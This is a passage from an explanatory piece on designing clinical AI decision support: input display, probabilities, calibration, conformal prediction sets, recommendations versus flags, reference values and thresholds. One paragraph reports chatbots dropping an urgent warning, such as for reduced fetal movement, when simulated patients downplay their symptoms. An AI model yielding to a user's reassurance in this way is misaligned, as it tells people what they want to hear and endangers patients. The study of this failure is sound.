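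The task may partly explain the lack of a gain. With only eight features to read and feedback on 12 houses, people could discover for themselves that bathrooms and build quality mattered, and those without a notice did. A hotline worker has hundreds of data elements and gets little immediate feedback, so a reminder of what the model lacks could be more useful there. A reminder could also matter more when the missing fact is an impression, such as a patient's distress, a case the experiment did not test.

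Users may also count the same information twice. Adding the type of heating to the model raised its accuracy by only 0.8%, because the other features already captured most of the information that heating gave about the price. A person told that the model lacks the heating type might adjust for something that the prediction already reflects. In the sepsis case, a doctor told that the system lacks the patient's breathing rate might add to the 18%, although the heart rate has already captured part of the same deterioration. Holstein and colleagues found no double counting, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, which made it easy to learn that the feature was of little use. Designers often can't measure the overlap, because a fact that the model lacks may not be in any dataset.

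### When users describe the case themselves

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms are both the user and the affected person, and the inputs are whatever they type. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) points out that patients generally leave necessary details out of their first message, partly because they don't know which ones matter. In one example, a person asks how to lower a lab value and only later mentions that a clinician had called it genetic and beyond their control.

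*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports a randomized study by Bean and colleagues (2026) with 1,298 members of the public. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to language models, the models named the right condition 94.9% of the time, but members of the public who consulted those models named it less than 34.5% of the time. These two figures don't show why the participants did worse. Participants may have left out symptoms, the models may have handled the conversation badly, or participants may have overlooked a correct suggestion. Showing users the inputs would help mainly with omitted symptoms. Still, the gap of more than 60 percentage points is a strong reason not to assume that a model will perform as well with a user's own account as when tested alone.

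Hua and colleagues wrote four cases to test how three models respond to an incomplete first message. One case opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which can lead to a life-threatening condition called ketoacidosis. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice in 9 of their 12 first replies. None of the three replies to the vomiting message asked about long-term illness or medication.

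The researchers then told the models to ask the most urgent questions first, correct unsafe plans, and end with a summary the patient could read to a clinician. None of the first replies now gave premature advice, and 10 of the 12 conversations contained a summary, up from none.

Such a summary shows patients some of the system's inputs, so a patient wrongly described as having no long-term illness can correct it. However, Hua and colleagues recorded only whether a summary was present, and they used scripted patients. The instruction also didn't reliably get the models to ask for the decisive facts, since only one of the three asked about illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting message. A summary of what the patient has said won't prompt them to mention something nobody asked about, so it should also list important unanswered questions.

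Models also fail to point out missing information. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and gave the shortened versions to four models to test whether they would acknowledge the gap, qualify their answer or ask a question. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 responses. One found 52% appropriate and the other 70%. Four language models acting as judges accepted between 66% and 84%, all more than the stricter clinician. The exact rates mean little because 14 of the 33 different prompts in the sample were still answerable after the cut, but even the more lenient clinician found 30% of the responses inappropriate. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise people how urgently to seek care, counts a request for information as a correct response. When a user writes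 only "I feel dizzy", the model should ask for the details it needs and add brief safety precautions.

Users can also mislead a model by playing down symptoms they have already described. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients who first described an emergency, such as a baby moving less during pregnancy, and then played it down without adding any medical facts. The chatbots recognized the emergency at first but dropped the warning when the patient seemed less worried. In tests, a chatbot for Kenya initially kept the warning in two of nine such scenarios. After revisions, versions built on two different models kept it in all nine. According to Hua and colleagues, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases also shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends minimized the symptoms.

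*SIM-UT* warns that user feedback is unlikely to expose this problem, because people rate agreeable replies as better and more trustworthy. A list of the reported symptoms could help. The reduced movement would stay on the list even after the patient had played it down, so the patient could see that the advice had changed although the facts had not.

### Clutter and users who don't look

One objection is that professionals' screens are already full and few people will check the inputs. Zhang and colleagues' interviews with six clinicians support this. All six had used a commercial sepsis alert whose interface included the percentage each factor contributed to the score, but only one knew about this display. One doctor said they just looked at the colour of the score. Another complained that everything was in the records system and that finding what mattered sometimes took too many clicks.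 An emergency doctor estimated that there were already more than 20 interruptions an hour.

Extra detail can also make errors harder to spot. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations led people to accept large errors they might otherwise have noticed. One of these experiments, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, involved unusual inputs.

This is a good argument against listing every input with every alert, because most readings are correct and a doctor who checks ten correct readings each time will soon stop checking. It is a weaker argument against showing only the exceptions, such as readings that are missing, substituted, out of date or different from the original record. The house-price experiment gives this some indirect support. Highlighting three features beside each prediction changed how people used the information, while the initial notice alone had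 little useful effect.

Many patients on a ward have no lactate result because nobody has had a reason to order one, and a warning for each of them would quickly become noise. The hospital could instead flag a missing value only when a plausible result would move the patient's risk across the threshold. The patient in the example would be flagged, because their risk is 10% at a lactate of 1.1 and 18% at 3.1, but a patient whose risk would only rise from 2% to 5% would not. The designers would have to choose the plausible range carefully, because a sufficiently extreme lactate might push almost anyone over the threshold.

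Automatic flags will miss some errors. The hotline's false zeros would have passed a check for blank or impossible values, although a comparison with the original records could have caught them. If a nurse labels a blood sample with the wrong patient's name, the system's input will match the laboratory record, and only someone who doubts that the result fits the patient is likely to catch the error. That person needs to be able to open the full list of inputs, even if most users never do.

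## The output: labels, probabilities and recommended actions

Suppose the lactate of 3.1 is correct and the sepsis system has estimated the patient's risk. The system could show the doctor that estimate, reduce it to a yes-or-no label, or recommend a treatment. Each form leaves a different part of the decision to the doctor.

| Form | What the doctor would see | What the doctor still has to judge |
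|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label | A sepsis alert | Whether the alert is right, and what to do about it |
| Probability | An 18% risk of sepsis within six hours | Whether 18% is high enough to act on, and how |
| Ranked list | Sepsis, dehydration and heart failure, in order of likelihood | Which one the patient has, or whether it is something else |
| Expected result of each option | The estimated risk of death with fluids, with a drug that raises blood pressure, and with neither | Whether the estimates hold for this patient, and how to weigh survival against side effects |
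| Recommended action | Advice to give up to a litre of fluid | Whether to accept it |

A label doesn't show how false alarms were weighed against missed cases. If the alert threshold is 15%, patients with predicted risks of 18% and 90% get the same alert, and patients at 2% and 14% get none. Whoever set the threshold decided how many false alarms were worth one early warning, and a doctor who sees only the label can't revisit that decision for a frail patient. If the system shows only a recommended action, the doctor also can't see which outcome was treated as most important.

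### What the output predicts, and by when

A risk of 18% means little unless the doctor knows what event it refers to and over what period. If a patient's risk were 18% in every six-hour block, it would be 55% over a full day (1 − 0.82⁴), so a doctor who mistook the six-hour figure for a daily one would put the daily risk at about a third of its true value.

The predicted event also needs a definition. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) selected patients with possible sepsis by whether they had microbial cultures taken and antibiotics prescribed within 24 hours of each other. That is a sensible way to search old records, but a model trained to predict that event would partly be predicting what doctors order, and its users should know that.

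The same researchers tested a system that recommends treatments, and its advice is unusually explicit about the outcome, the period and the comparison. The physician reads that, compared with other plans given to similar patients, the recommended plan was associated with the lowest risk of death during the admission if given over the next four hours. Because the outcome is stated, a physician can notice when it is the wrong one for the patient. One test case was a man with metastatic cancer who wanted treatment so that he could go home to his family, and the plan with the lowest risk of death in hospital may not be the one that gets him home.

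Estimating the risk of several options is harder than estimating a single risk, because each patient in the records received only one treatment at a time. This system finds the 100 most similar past cases, splits them by which of 12 treatment plans they received, and counts the deaths. If the cases were spread evenly, each plan would have about eight patients, and one more death would raise its estimated risk by 12 percentage points. Doctors also tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, which can make a helpful drug look dangerous. The researchers reduced this problem by matching patients on a score of illness severity, but the score can't include everything a doctor saw at the bedside.

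*Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (Herter, Khuc and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for Dutch general practices that showed a bar chart of the expected outcome of each treatment for a urinary tract infection, based on similar patients in a database of 122,203 infections. Clicking on a treatment showed how many patients the estimate was based on. After four months of use in 2018, 67% of survey respondents trusted the output and 52% agreed that it supported their decisions, but 66% were unsure whether it improved patients' outcomes. Only 67 of the 263 invited users responded, and they were probably more enthusiastic than the rest. A companion paper associated the tool with better treatment success, but users had no way of seeing this themselves.

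### Calibrated probabilities

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event occurs among cases assigned that probability. To check the sepsis system, a hospital could review the records of 200 past patients whose estimated risk was about 18%. If 36 of them developed sepsis within six hours, the system is calibrated at that level. If only 12 did, the rate was 6% and the system overstated the risk threefold.

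Many classifiers return scores that look like probabilities because they fall between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. But *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) points out that modern neural networks don't produce calibrated scores by themselves. Answers with a score of 0.9 may be right only 75% of the time. Developers can use past cases to correct the scores, but the correction may fail in a hospital with different patients.

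Calibration alone doesn't make a probability useful. If a system gave every patient the ward's average risk, its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor couldn't use them to decide whom to see first.

### The risk and the uncertainty about the risk

Two patients can have the same estimated sepsis risk, 18%, based on very different amounts of evidence. For one, the system has 5,000 closely similar past patients, 900 of whom developed sepsis, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 19%. For the other, it has 11 similar patients, 2 of whom developed sepsis, and the interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

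The first doctor knows the risk well but still can't know whether this patient will be among the 18%. The second doctor hardly knows the risk, and should give more weight to the patient's appearance. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and the second epistemic, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* draws this distinction for systems that classify cells. More past cases would narrow the second patient's interval but wouldn't show whether the first patient will be among the 18%. A new test, such as those the SepsisLab prototype suggests, might help with either patient because it adds information about that patient.

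The word "confidence" makes the confusion worse. In a yes/no task, a system's confidence usually means the probability it gives to the more likely answer, so an 18% risk of sepsis becomes 82% confidence that the patient will not develop it. Since the alert fires at 15%, the screen could show a sepsis alert next to "confidence: 82%", and many doctors would think the patient almost certainly has sepsis. Naming the event beside the number, as in "risk of sepsis: 18%", avoids this mistake.

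### Whether confidence scores help

The argument for confidence scores is that users who know when the system is likely to be right can follow it in those cases and rely on themselves in the others. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 online workers, who predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants saw eight characteristics, such as age, occupation and marital status, and the percentage of people with each characteristic who earned more than $50,000. They practised on 20 cases and then decided 40, gaining 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 for a wrong one.

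For each case, participants first made their own prediction. They then saw the information for their group and chose between their own answer and the model's. Some groups saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated, and they picked cases evenly from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%. Some groups had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it.

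Participants who saw the model's confidence scores chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern held even when participants couldn't see the model's prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy call this an improvement in "trust calibration", although they measured how often participants relied on the model.

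Showing the model's confidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of participants' final decisions. Participants alone were right in 65% of cases, and the model was right in 75%. When the model's confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. When its confidence was low, participants were also unsure, and their own answers were no better than the model's.

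Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the model is right with probability *c* in a certain kind of yes/no case, the user is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The model is the right one with probability

*c*(1 − *h*) / [*c*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*)*h*],

which is above one half exactly when *c* is greater than *h*. With a model at 55%, a user who gets 70% of such cases right should keep their own answer, because the model wins only 34% of their disagreements. A user who gets 52% right should still switch. A confidence score supplies *c*, but users also need an idea of *h*, and few people have a record of how often they are right in each kind of case. The participants in the income experiment were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. By this rule they would have done best to follow it throughout, so a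 warning that it was unsure had little to offer them.

Knowledge that the model lacks could raise *h*, and the experimenters tried to give participants some. Half of the confidence groups and half of the others worked with a model that did not receive marital status, and were told so. This made no significant difference to reliance, but marital status added little to the model's accuracy, which was 83% without it and 84% with it. A doctor who can see that a patient is grey and sweating may know much more than a system that works from lab values. A confidence score ought to be most useful in that situation, which this experiment doesn't represent. With nine participants in each of eight groups, the experiment also couldn't have detected a small gain in accuracy.

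A miscalibrated confidence score can make users less accurate. Suppose a system shows 90% confidence in a group of cases but gets only 60% of them right, while a doctor working alone gets 70% right. A doctor who compares 90% with 70% will reasonably defer to the system, and her accuracy will fall to 60%. A hospital that can't check the score's calibration on its own patients therefore has a good reason to leave it out, even if clinicians rate it highly when they see it on a list. The same problem arises when a language model expresses its confidence in words.

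### Matching the form to the question

The clearest comparison of output forms comes from dermatology. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people in 41 countries sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of which were malignant. More than half of the people were board-certified dermatologists. Participants diagnosed each image alone, then again with one form of support. Three of the forms came from the same neural network: a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and a set of similar images with known diagnoses.

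Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants saw the seven probabilities, but it did not improve when they saw the malignancy probability or the similar images. A doctor can't tell from an 84% probability of malignancy whether the lesion is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma, as participants had to. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the single probability may still suit a yes/no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy, but they didn't test that. Since the network was the same, the comparison is good evidence that a form of output can leave some of the system's useful information unused.

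The order and size of the probabilities also influenced people. Participants who changed their diagnosis almost always switched to the network's first choice, and did so more often when its probability was far above that of their own answer. Those who kept a different answer usually did so only if the network ranked it second or third. The least experienced group changed 26.0% of their diagnoses and the most experienced 14.7%. Experts who were confident in their first diagnosis gained nothing from the support, while those who weren't gained 13.4 percentage points.

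This responsiveness is dangerous when the output is wrong. In a further test with 155 of the participants, the probabilities were swapped so that the network favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The swapped probabilities looked exactly like those that had helped before, but a median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a median loss of 6.3, and participants at every level of experience did worse.

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) replicated the main gain with a different model. In the study, 41 clinicians classified lesions into seven classes with and without a system that gave several probabilities. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with the system, and the least competent clinicians gained the most. The system alone scored 81%, so on average the clinicians added nothing measurable to it. The study tested only this form of output, so it did not repeat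 the 2020 comparison between forms.

### Prediction sets

A list of seven probabilities is easy to scan, but a system may have to choose among hundreds of diagnoses. A prediction set is a shorter list that contains the right answer with a stated frequency, such as 90%. The usual method is called conformal prediction, and it works like this:

1. Take 99 past cases with known diagnoses that nobody used to train the model. For each, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. If it gave the right answer 70%, the score is 0.30. High scores mark the cases where the model did badly.
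2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. (For *n* cases and an error rate *α*, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.) Suppose the cut-off is 0.85.
3. Score every possible diagnosis for the new patient in the same way, and list each one with a score no higher than 0.85. This means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

For a breathless patient, the result might look like this:

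| Possible cause | Model's probability | Score | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 48% | 0.52 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 27% | 0.73 | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16% | 0.84 | Yes |
| Asthma | 9% | 0.91 | No |

Another patient, for whom the model gave pneumonia 92%, would get a set with one diagnosis.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, the score is at or below the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis. The method therefore reaches 90% coverage even with a poor or uncalibrated model, though a poor model produces longer lists.

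The guarantee holds on average across patients, not for each one. If the set contains the right diagnosis for 76 of 80 straightforward patients but only 14 of 20 difficult ones, coverage is 90% overall but 70% for the patients with whom the doctor most needs help. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that a guarantee for each case has been proved impossible without assumptions about the data. Developers can guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance by calculating a separate cut-off for each, if they have enough past cases in every group.

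The coverage guarantee is also an average over the sets of past cases a hospital might use to set its cut-off. With 99 cases and a 90% target, a particular hospital's cut-off could easily give anything from 83% to 95% coverage. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for any number of past cases, inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few. The skin-lesion system in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* used about 500, which would narrow the range to roughly 87% to 93%.

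A short list also doesn't prove that the system is reliable, because its length mostly reflects the model's estimate of how ambiguous the case is. If a patient has a disease that was not in the training data, the model may still assign 92% probability to one familiar diagnosis and list only that one.

### Trials of prediction sets

The first of the two papers by Cresswell and colleagues reports a randomized trial in which 450 online participants named objects in photographs, identified emotions in social media comments, or classified proper names. One group worked without the model. A second group always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third group saw a prediction set of varying size. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

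People given prediction sets were more accurate than those given three answers in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with three answers. Part of the advantage probably came from the sets being shorter, with an average of 2.49 emotions. Lengthening them to an average of 2.77 reduced accuracy to 56.9%. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer, which people could take as a strong recommendation.

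In the three tasks, participants picked an answer from the set in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases, close to the coverage they had been told to expect. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to tell when to trust sets that vary in size. But the overall rates don't show whether people went outside the set when it lacked the correct answer. In two of the tasks, the model's first choice alone was also more accurate than people who saw the set.

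The trial can't show that sets are a better display than calibrated probabilities, because no group saw the probabilities. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of sets for decisions remains unclear because coverage has no clear relation to what the decision-maker wants. For example, a blood clot would drop off the breathless patient's list if the model gave it a 10% probability, although many doctors would order a scan at 10% because a missed clot can kill. The set treats every missed diagnosis as equally bad, whereas a doctor who sees the probabilities can apply a lower threshold to the clot than to less dangerous diagnoses.

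Users should also be free to choose an option that isn't on the list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites work on the harm that can follow when people must choose from the list. A doctor restricted to a list that omits the correct diagnosis will be wrong, even if they would have made that diagnosis alone.

The second paper found that sets help some groups more than others. In further randomized trials on three tasks, Cresswell and colleagues compared ordinary sets with sets that had equal coverage for every group in the data. Equal coverage increased the differences between groups in how much people's accuracy improved, even though it sounds fairer. If a skin-cancer system is worse at reading images of dark skin, it can include the correct diagnosis for 90% of those patients only by listing more diagnoses, and longer lists help the doctor less.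 The researchers recommend aiming for sets of equal size across groups instead. Their participants were paid volunteers who saw no probabilities, and neither paper tested clinicians at work.

### Recommendations and flags

A recommendation gives the user an answer to accept or reject, whereas a flag states a fact or a risk and leaves the user to decide what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this difference protects people from a biased system. The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls about a man in a mental health crisis. Participants had to choose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him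 as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group worked without AI. The others received advice from an unbiased language model or from one the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice came either as a recommendation to call the police or send medical help, or as a flag for risk of violence.

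Without AI, participants treated the men alike regardless of race or religion. With recommendations from the biased model, the odds that clinicians called the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. If the chance of a police call were 40% for white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would make it 51% for African-American men. When the same biased model gave flags instead of recommendations, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant difference by race or religion.

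The flags seem to have worked mainly because they influenced people less. Non-experts hardly responded to them whether the model was biased or not, so they also lost whatever value the unbiased advice had. Clinicians responded to the unbiased flags but not to the biased ones, which looks more like correct use. However, the biased model also raised flags more often and may have seemed unreasonable. Also, when the model favoured medical help, the recommendation groups read an explicit suggestion, while the flag groups saw no flag. The confidence intervals for the two styles overlap, too. Among clinicians who saw biased flags, the odds ratio for African-American men was 1.12, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.65.

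### Advice on treating sepsis

Physicians had many more options in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, and the most direct advice did best. Between October and December 2025, 228 US critical care physicians decided four to six difficult cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Five sepsis experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

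The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice. The system had appeared to outperform the original doctors on the records of 6,928 patients, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The experiment used only complex cases.

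| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a recommended treatment did significantly better than those shown options to avoid. Their decisions were also far better than the advice itself, but so were those of physicians who received no advice. The fairer comparison is with these unaided physicians, and the difference of nine percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any of the three forms of advice improved treatment.

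The study does show that recommending one treatment plan can affect how often physicians choose others. The researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and called a plan adjacent if it was one step from the recommended plan. For example, if the system recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor is adjacent. When the recommended plan was poor, physicians chose adjacent plans in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% without advice. When it was good, they chose adjacent plans in 21.3% of cases, compared with 48.7% without advice. With poor advice, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

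For a woman with a kidney infection, a plan that made the vasopressor conditional on her response to fluids became 24 percentage points more common. The system could not have recommended this plan because its model did not include conditional plans. If an experiment recorded only whether physicians followed the advice, choosing this plan would count as rejecting the advice. The simple definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance don't fit such decisions well, because a physician with 16 options can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose wrongly, or use part of it and choose well.

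Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation led physicians to reconsider the patient and adapt the advice. One participant wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only seven participants wrote that the AI made them rethink the case, the researchers added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data, and the increase under poor advice was not significant by itself. Physicians also chose the recommended plan itself more often, 26.8% of the time with advice compared with 8.0% without it. This shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so some physicians followed bad recommendations without adapting them.

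The less direct forms did not prevent over-reliance either. When the options to consider were poor, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, up from 1.8% without advice. Some were frustrated that the options contradicted each other. When the system wrongly warned against a good plan, use of that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three participants said they would rather know what to do than what to avoid.

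These results are compatible with those of Adam and colleagues because the decisions were so different. A dispatcher with two options can only follow or reject a recommendation to call the police. A physician can be influenced by a recommendation without following all of it, for example by keeping the fluids and changing the drug. A hospital choosing between a recommendation and a list of options would have to try both with its own clinicians, on cases where the advice is wrong. It would have to record the treatment they chose as well as whether it matched the advice.

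## Reference values: normal ranges, base rates and thresholds

A doctor may know what an 18% risk of sepsis refers to and still not know whether it is high. To interpret a number, people need another to compare it with. Someone who has never ordered a lactate test can't tell whether 3.1 mmol/L is slightly abnormal or dangerous.

Professionals have the same difficulty with AI outputs. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers on AI interfaces for health professionals. The designers of one system, which predicted how likely a patient was to drop out, realized that clinicians might not know whether a probability was high without seeing the predictions for all patients. A common solution in the review is to mark the patient's place on a chart of results from similar patients.

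### References for inputs and for outputs

| Reference value | In the sepsis case | What it helps the doctor judge |
|---|---|---|
| **For an input** | | |
| Normal range | Lactate is 3.1, and healthy people are usually below about 2 | Whether the reading is unusual for a healthy person |
| The patient's earlier value | Lactate was 1.4 four hours ago | Whether the patient is getting worse |
| Peer average | The ward average is 1.1 | Whether the reading is unusual on this ward |
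| **For an output** | | |
| Base rate | 4% of ward patients develop sepsis within six hours | How the patient's risk compares with the average |
| Threshold | The system alerts at 15% | Whether the hospital wants someone to act |
| Percentile | The risk is higher than for 97% of the ward | Whom to see first |
| Established score or colleague's judgement | The nurse who examined the patient is worried | Whether another source agrees |

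Laboratories usually set a normal range to cover 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it on any single test. With 20 independent tests, 64% of healthy people have at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95²⁰), so a screen that marks every out-of-range input in red will mark something for most patients. A normal range also doesn't show how much the model relied on a reading. Feature contributions are meant to show that, but developers measure them from a baseline other than the normal range.

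Some inputs have no established range. For example, a model may use the standard deviation of a vital sign over several hours, which few clinicians have ever had to interpret. Sheng and colleagues describe a system that solved this by showing the range that covered 95% of low-risk patients.

The patient's own earlier value can matter more than any range. A creatinine of 2.2 mg/dL (creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function) is expected in someone with chronic kidney disease who has had that level for years, but in someone whose level was 0.9 last week, it may mean the kidneys are failing. The normal range alone doesn't distinguish these patients. A change can also be worrying within the range, as when a heart rate that is normally 50 rises to 95.

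An established score or a colleague's judgement is most useful when it draws on information that the system lacks. Suppose the hospital also uses an older bedside score that includes heart rate. If the monitor's sensor has slipped and gives a falsely high reading of 118, both the score and the AI's estimate will be too high, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right. A nurse who has felt the patient's pulse can catch the error.

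### One risk beside different references

The patient's 18% risk of developing sepsis within six hours is 4.5 times the ward average of 4%, but 82 of 100 such patients will not develop it in that time. Both statements are accurate, though the risk sounds like an emergency in the first and a false alarm in the second.

| Shown beside the 18% | First impression |
|---|---|
| Ward average of 4% | Alarming |
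| Average of 25% in intensive care | Reassuring |
| Alert threshold of 15% | Borderline |
| "82 of 100 such patients do not develop sepsis" | Reassuring |
| "Higher than 97% of the ward" | Alarming |
| The same patient's risk of 30% two hours ago | Improving |

The risk is 18% in every row. A designer who picks one reference therefore influences how urgent the case seems, even without meaning to.

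Ratios are especially easy to misread because they hide the size of the risk. A patient at 0.9% on a ward with an average of 0.2% is also at 4.5 times the average, and 99 of 100 such patients will be fine. Descriptions of treatment benefits have the same problem. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* compares a treatment that cuts a risk from 10% to 5% with one that cuts it from 2% to 1%. Both halve the risk, but the first helps five people in 100 and the second helps one. According to the paper, both lay people and health professionals find the relative figure more convincing.

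Relative risk reductions can mislead users. In *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, clinicians estimated the chance that a treatment would prevent an illness in a particular patient. Most gave a figure close to the relative reduction, and between a third and a half gave a figure above it. Those who overestimated the benefit were more likely to recommend the treatment in their own practice. In *Communicating Absolute Fracture Risk Reduction and the Acceptance of Treatment for Osteoporosis*, 23.7% of participants who saw the relative benefit and then the absolute one withdrew their earlier acceptance of treatment.

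Neither of these studies involved AI, but a risk model can show its output as either an absolute or a relative risk. Australian general practitioners interviewed for *Melanoma risk assessment and management* mostly preferred relative risks for educating patients. One thought absolute risk was more helpful to clinicians but "relative risk is more useful when you're trying to influence behaviour change". This is a reason to expect relative risks to persuade people to change their behaviour, whether or not they should.

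Percentiles have a similar weakness. Somebody is always in the top tenth of the ward for risk, even on a night when nobody needs urgent attention. If 2% of released defendants commit a violent offence, a defendant ranked as riskier than 90% of the others might still have a risk of only 6%. A loan applicant with a 3% risk of default could look safe among credit card applicants and risky among mortgage applicants. A peer average, such as the state average that one teacher interviewed by Mansi and colleagues liked to see, can't show whether a pupil is ready for a particular course. Percentiles are better suited to deciding who comes first when there isn't enough time or money for everyone.

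A base rate is most useful when the system returns only a label. Suppose an alert catches 80% of patients who will develop sepsis and also goes off for 10% of those who won't. If 40 of the 1,000 patients on a ward will develop sepsis, the alert catches 32 of them and also goes off for 96 of the other 960, so only 25% of alerts are right. If the base rate were 1%, about 7% would be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives the same calculation for breast cancer screening and notes that physicians often mistake the 80% for the chance that a patient with a positive result has cancer.

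A calibrated probability already takes the base rate into account. A doctor who sees an 18% risk of sepsis next to a ward average of 4%, and lowers her estimate because sepsis is rare, corrects for the same fact twice. A label such as "This risk already reflects how common sepsis is on the ward" could prevent this.

### Where a threshold comes from

Of the references in the sepsis case, only the threshold bears directly on whether to act. It depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the patient's risk, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a missed case, with correct decisions costing nothing. If the doctor acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, because she may be treating someone who would not have developed sepsis. If she doesn't act, it is *pM*. Acting is better when

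(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. With a threshold of 15%, *M*/*F* is 0.85/0.15, so the hospital is treating a missed case as about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio would be 19 at a threshold of 5% and 2.3 at a threshold of 30%.

If one missed case is as bad as about 5.67 false alarms, acting is better for patients with an 18% risk. Among 100 such patients, acting on all of them causes 82 false alarms, while acting on none misses 18 cases, which is as bad as 102 false alarms. At a 10% risk, acting causes 90 false alarms and not acting is as bad as only 57, so not acting is better.

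*M* includes only harm that acting could have prevented. If doctors discover that treatment at the time of the alert prevents half as much harm as they thought, *M* falls by half and the threshold rises from 15% to 26%. The rule also works only if the risks are calibrated. If the system overstates every risk threefold, a hospital that acts at a displayed 15% is really acting at 5%, as if a missed case were 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

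Different actions also need different thresholds. Examining a patient takes little effort. If missing a case is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, the threshold for examining is about 2%. Antibiotics can have side effects, and if missing a case is only four times as bad as prescribing them unnecessarily, the threshold for prescribing is 20%. The patient at 18% should then get an examination but not yet antibiotics. If a screen shows "threshold: 15%" without naming an action, the doctor has to guess which action it applies to.

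A threshold is partly a judgement about whose harm matters and how much, though it can look like a medical fact. Sometimes nobody has made that judgement deliberately, for instance if a hospital set its threshold at 15% because its nurses could handle only ten alerts a shift. In a bail decision, a false alarm harms a defendant who is kept in jail but would not have offended, while a missed case harms a member of the public.

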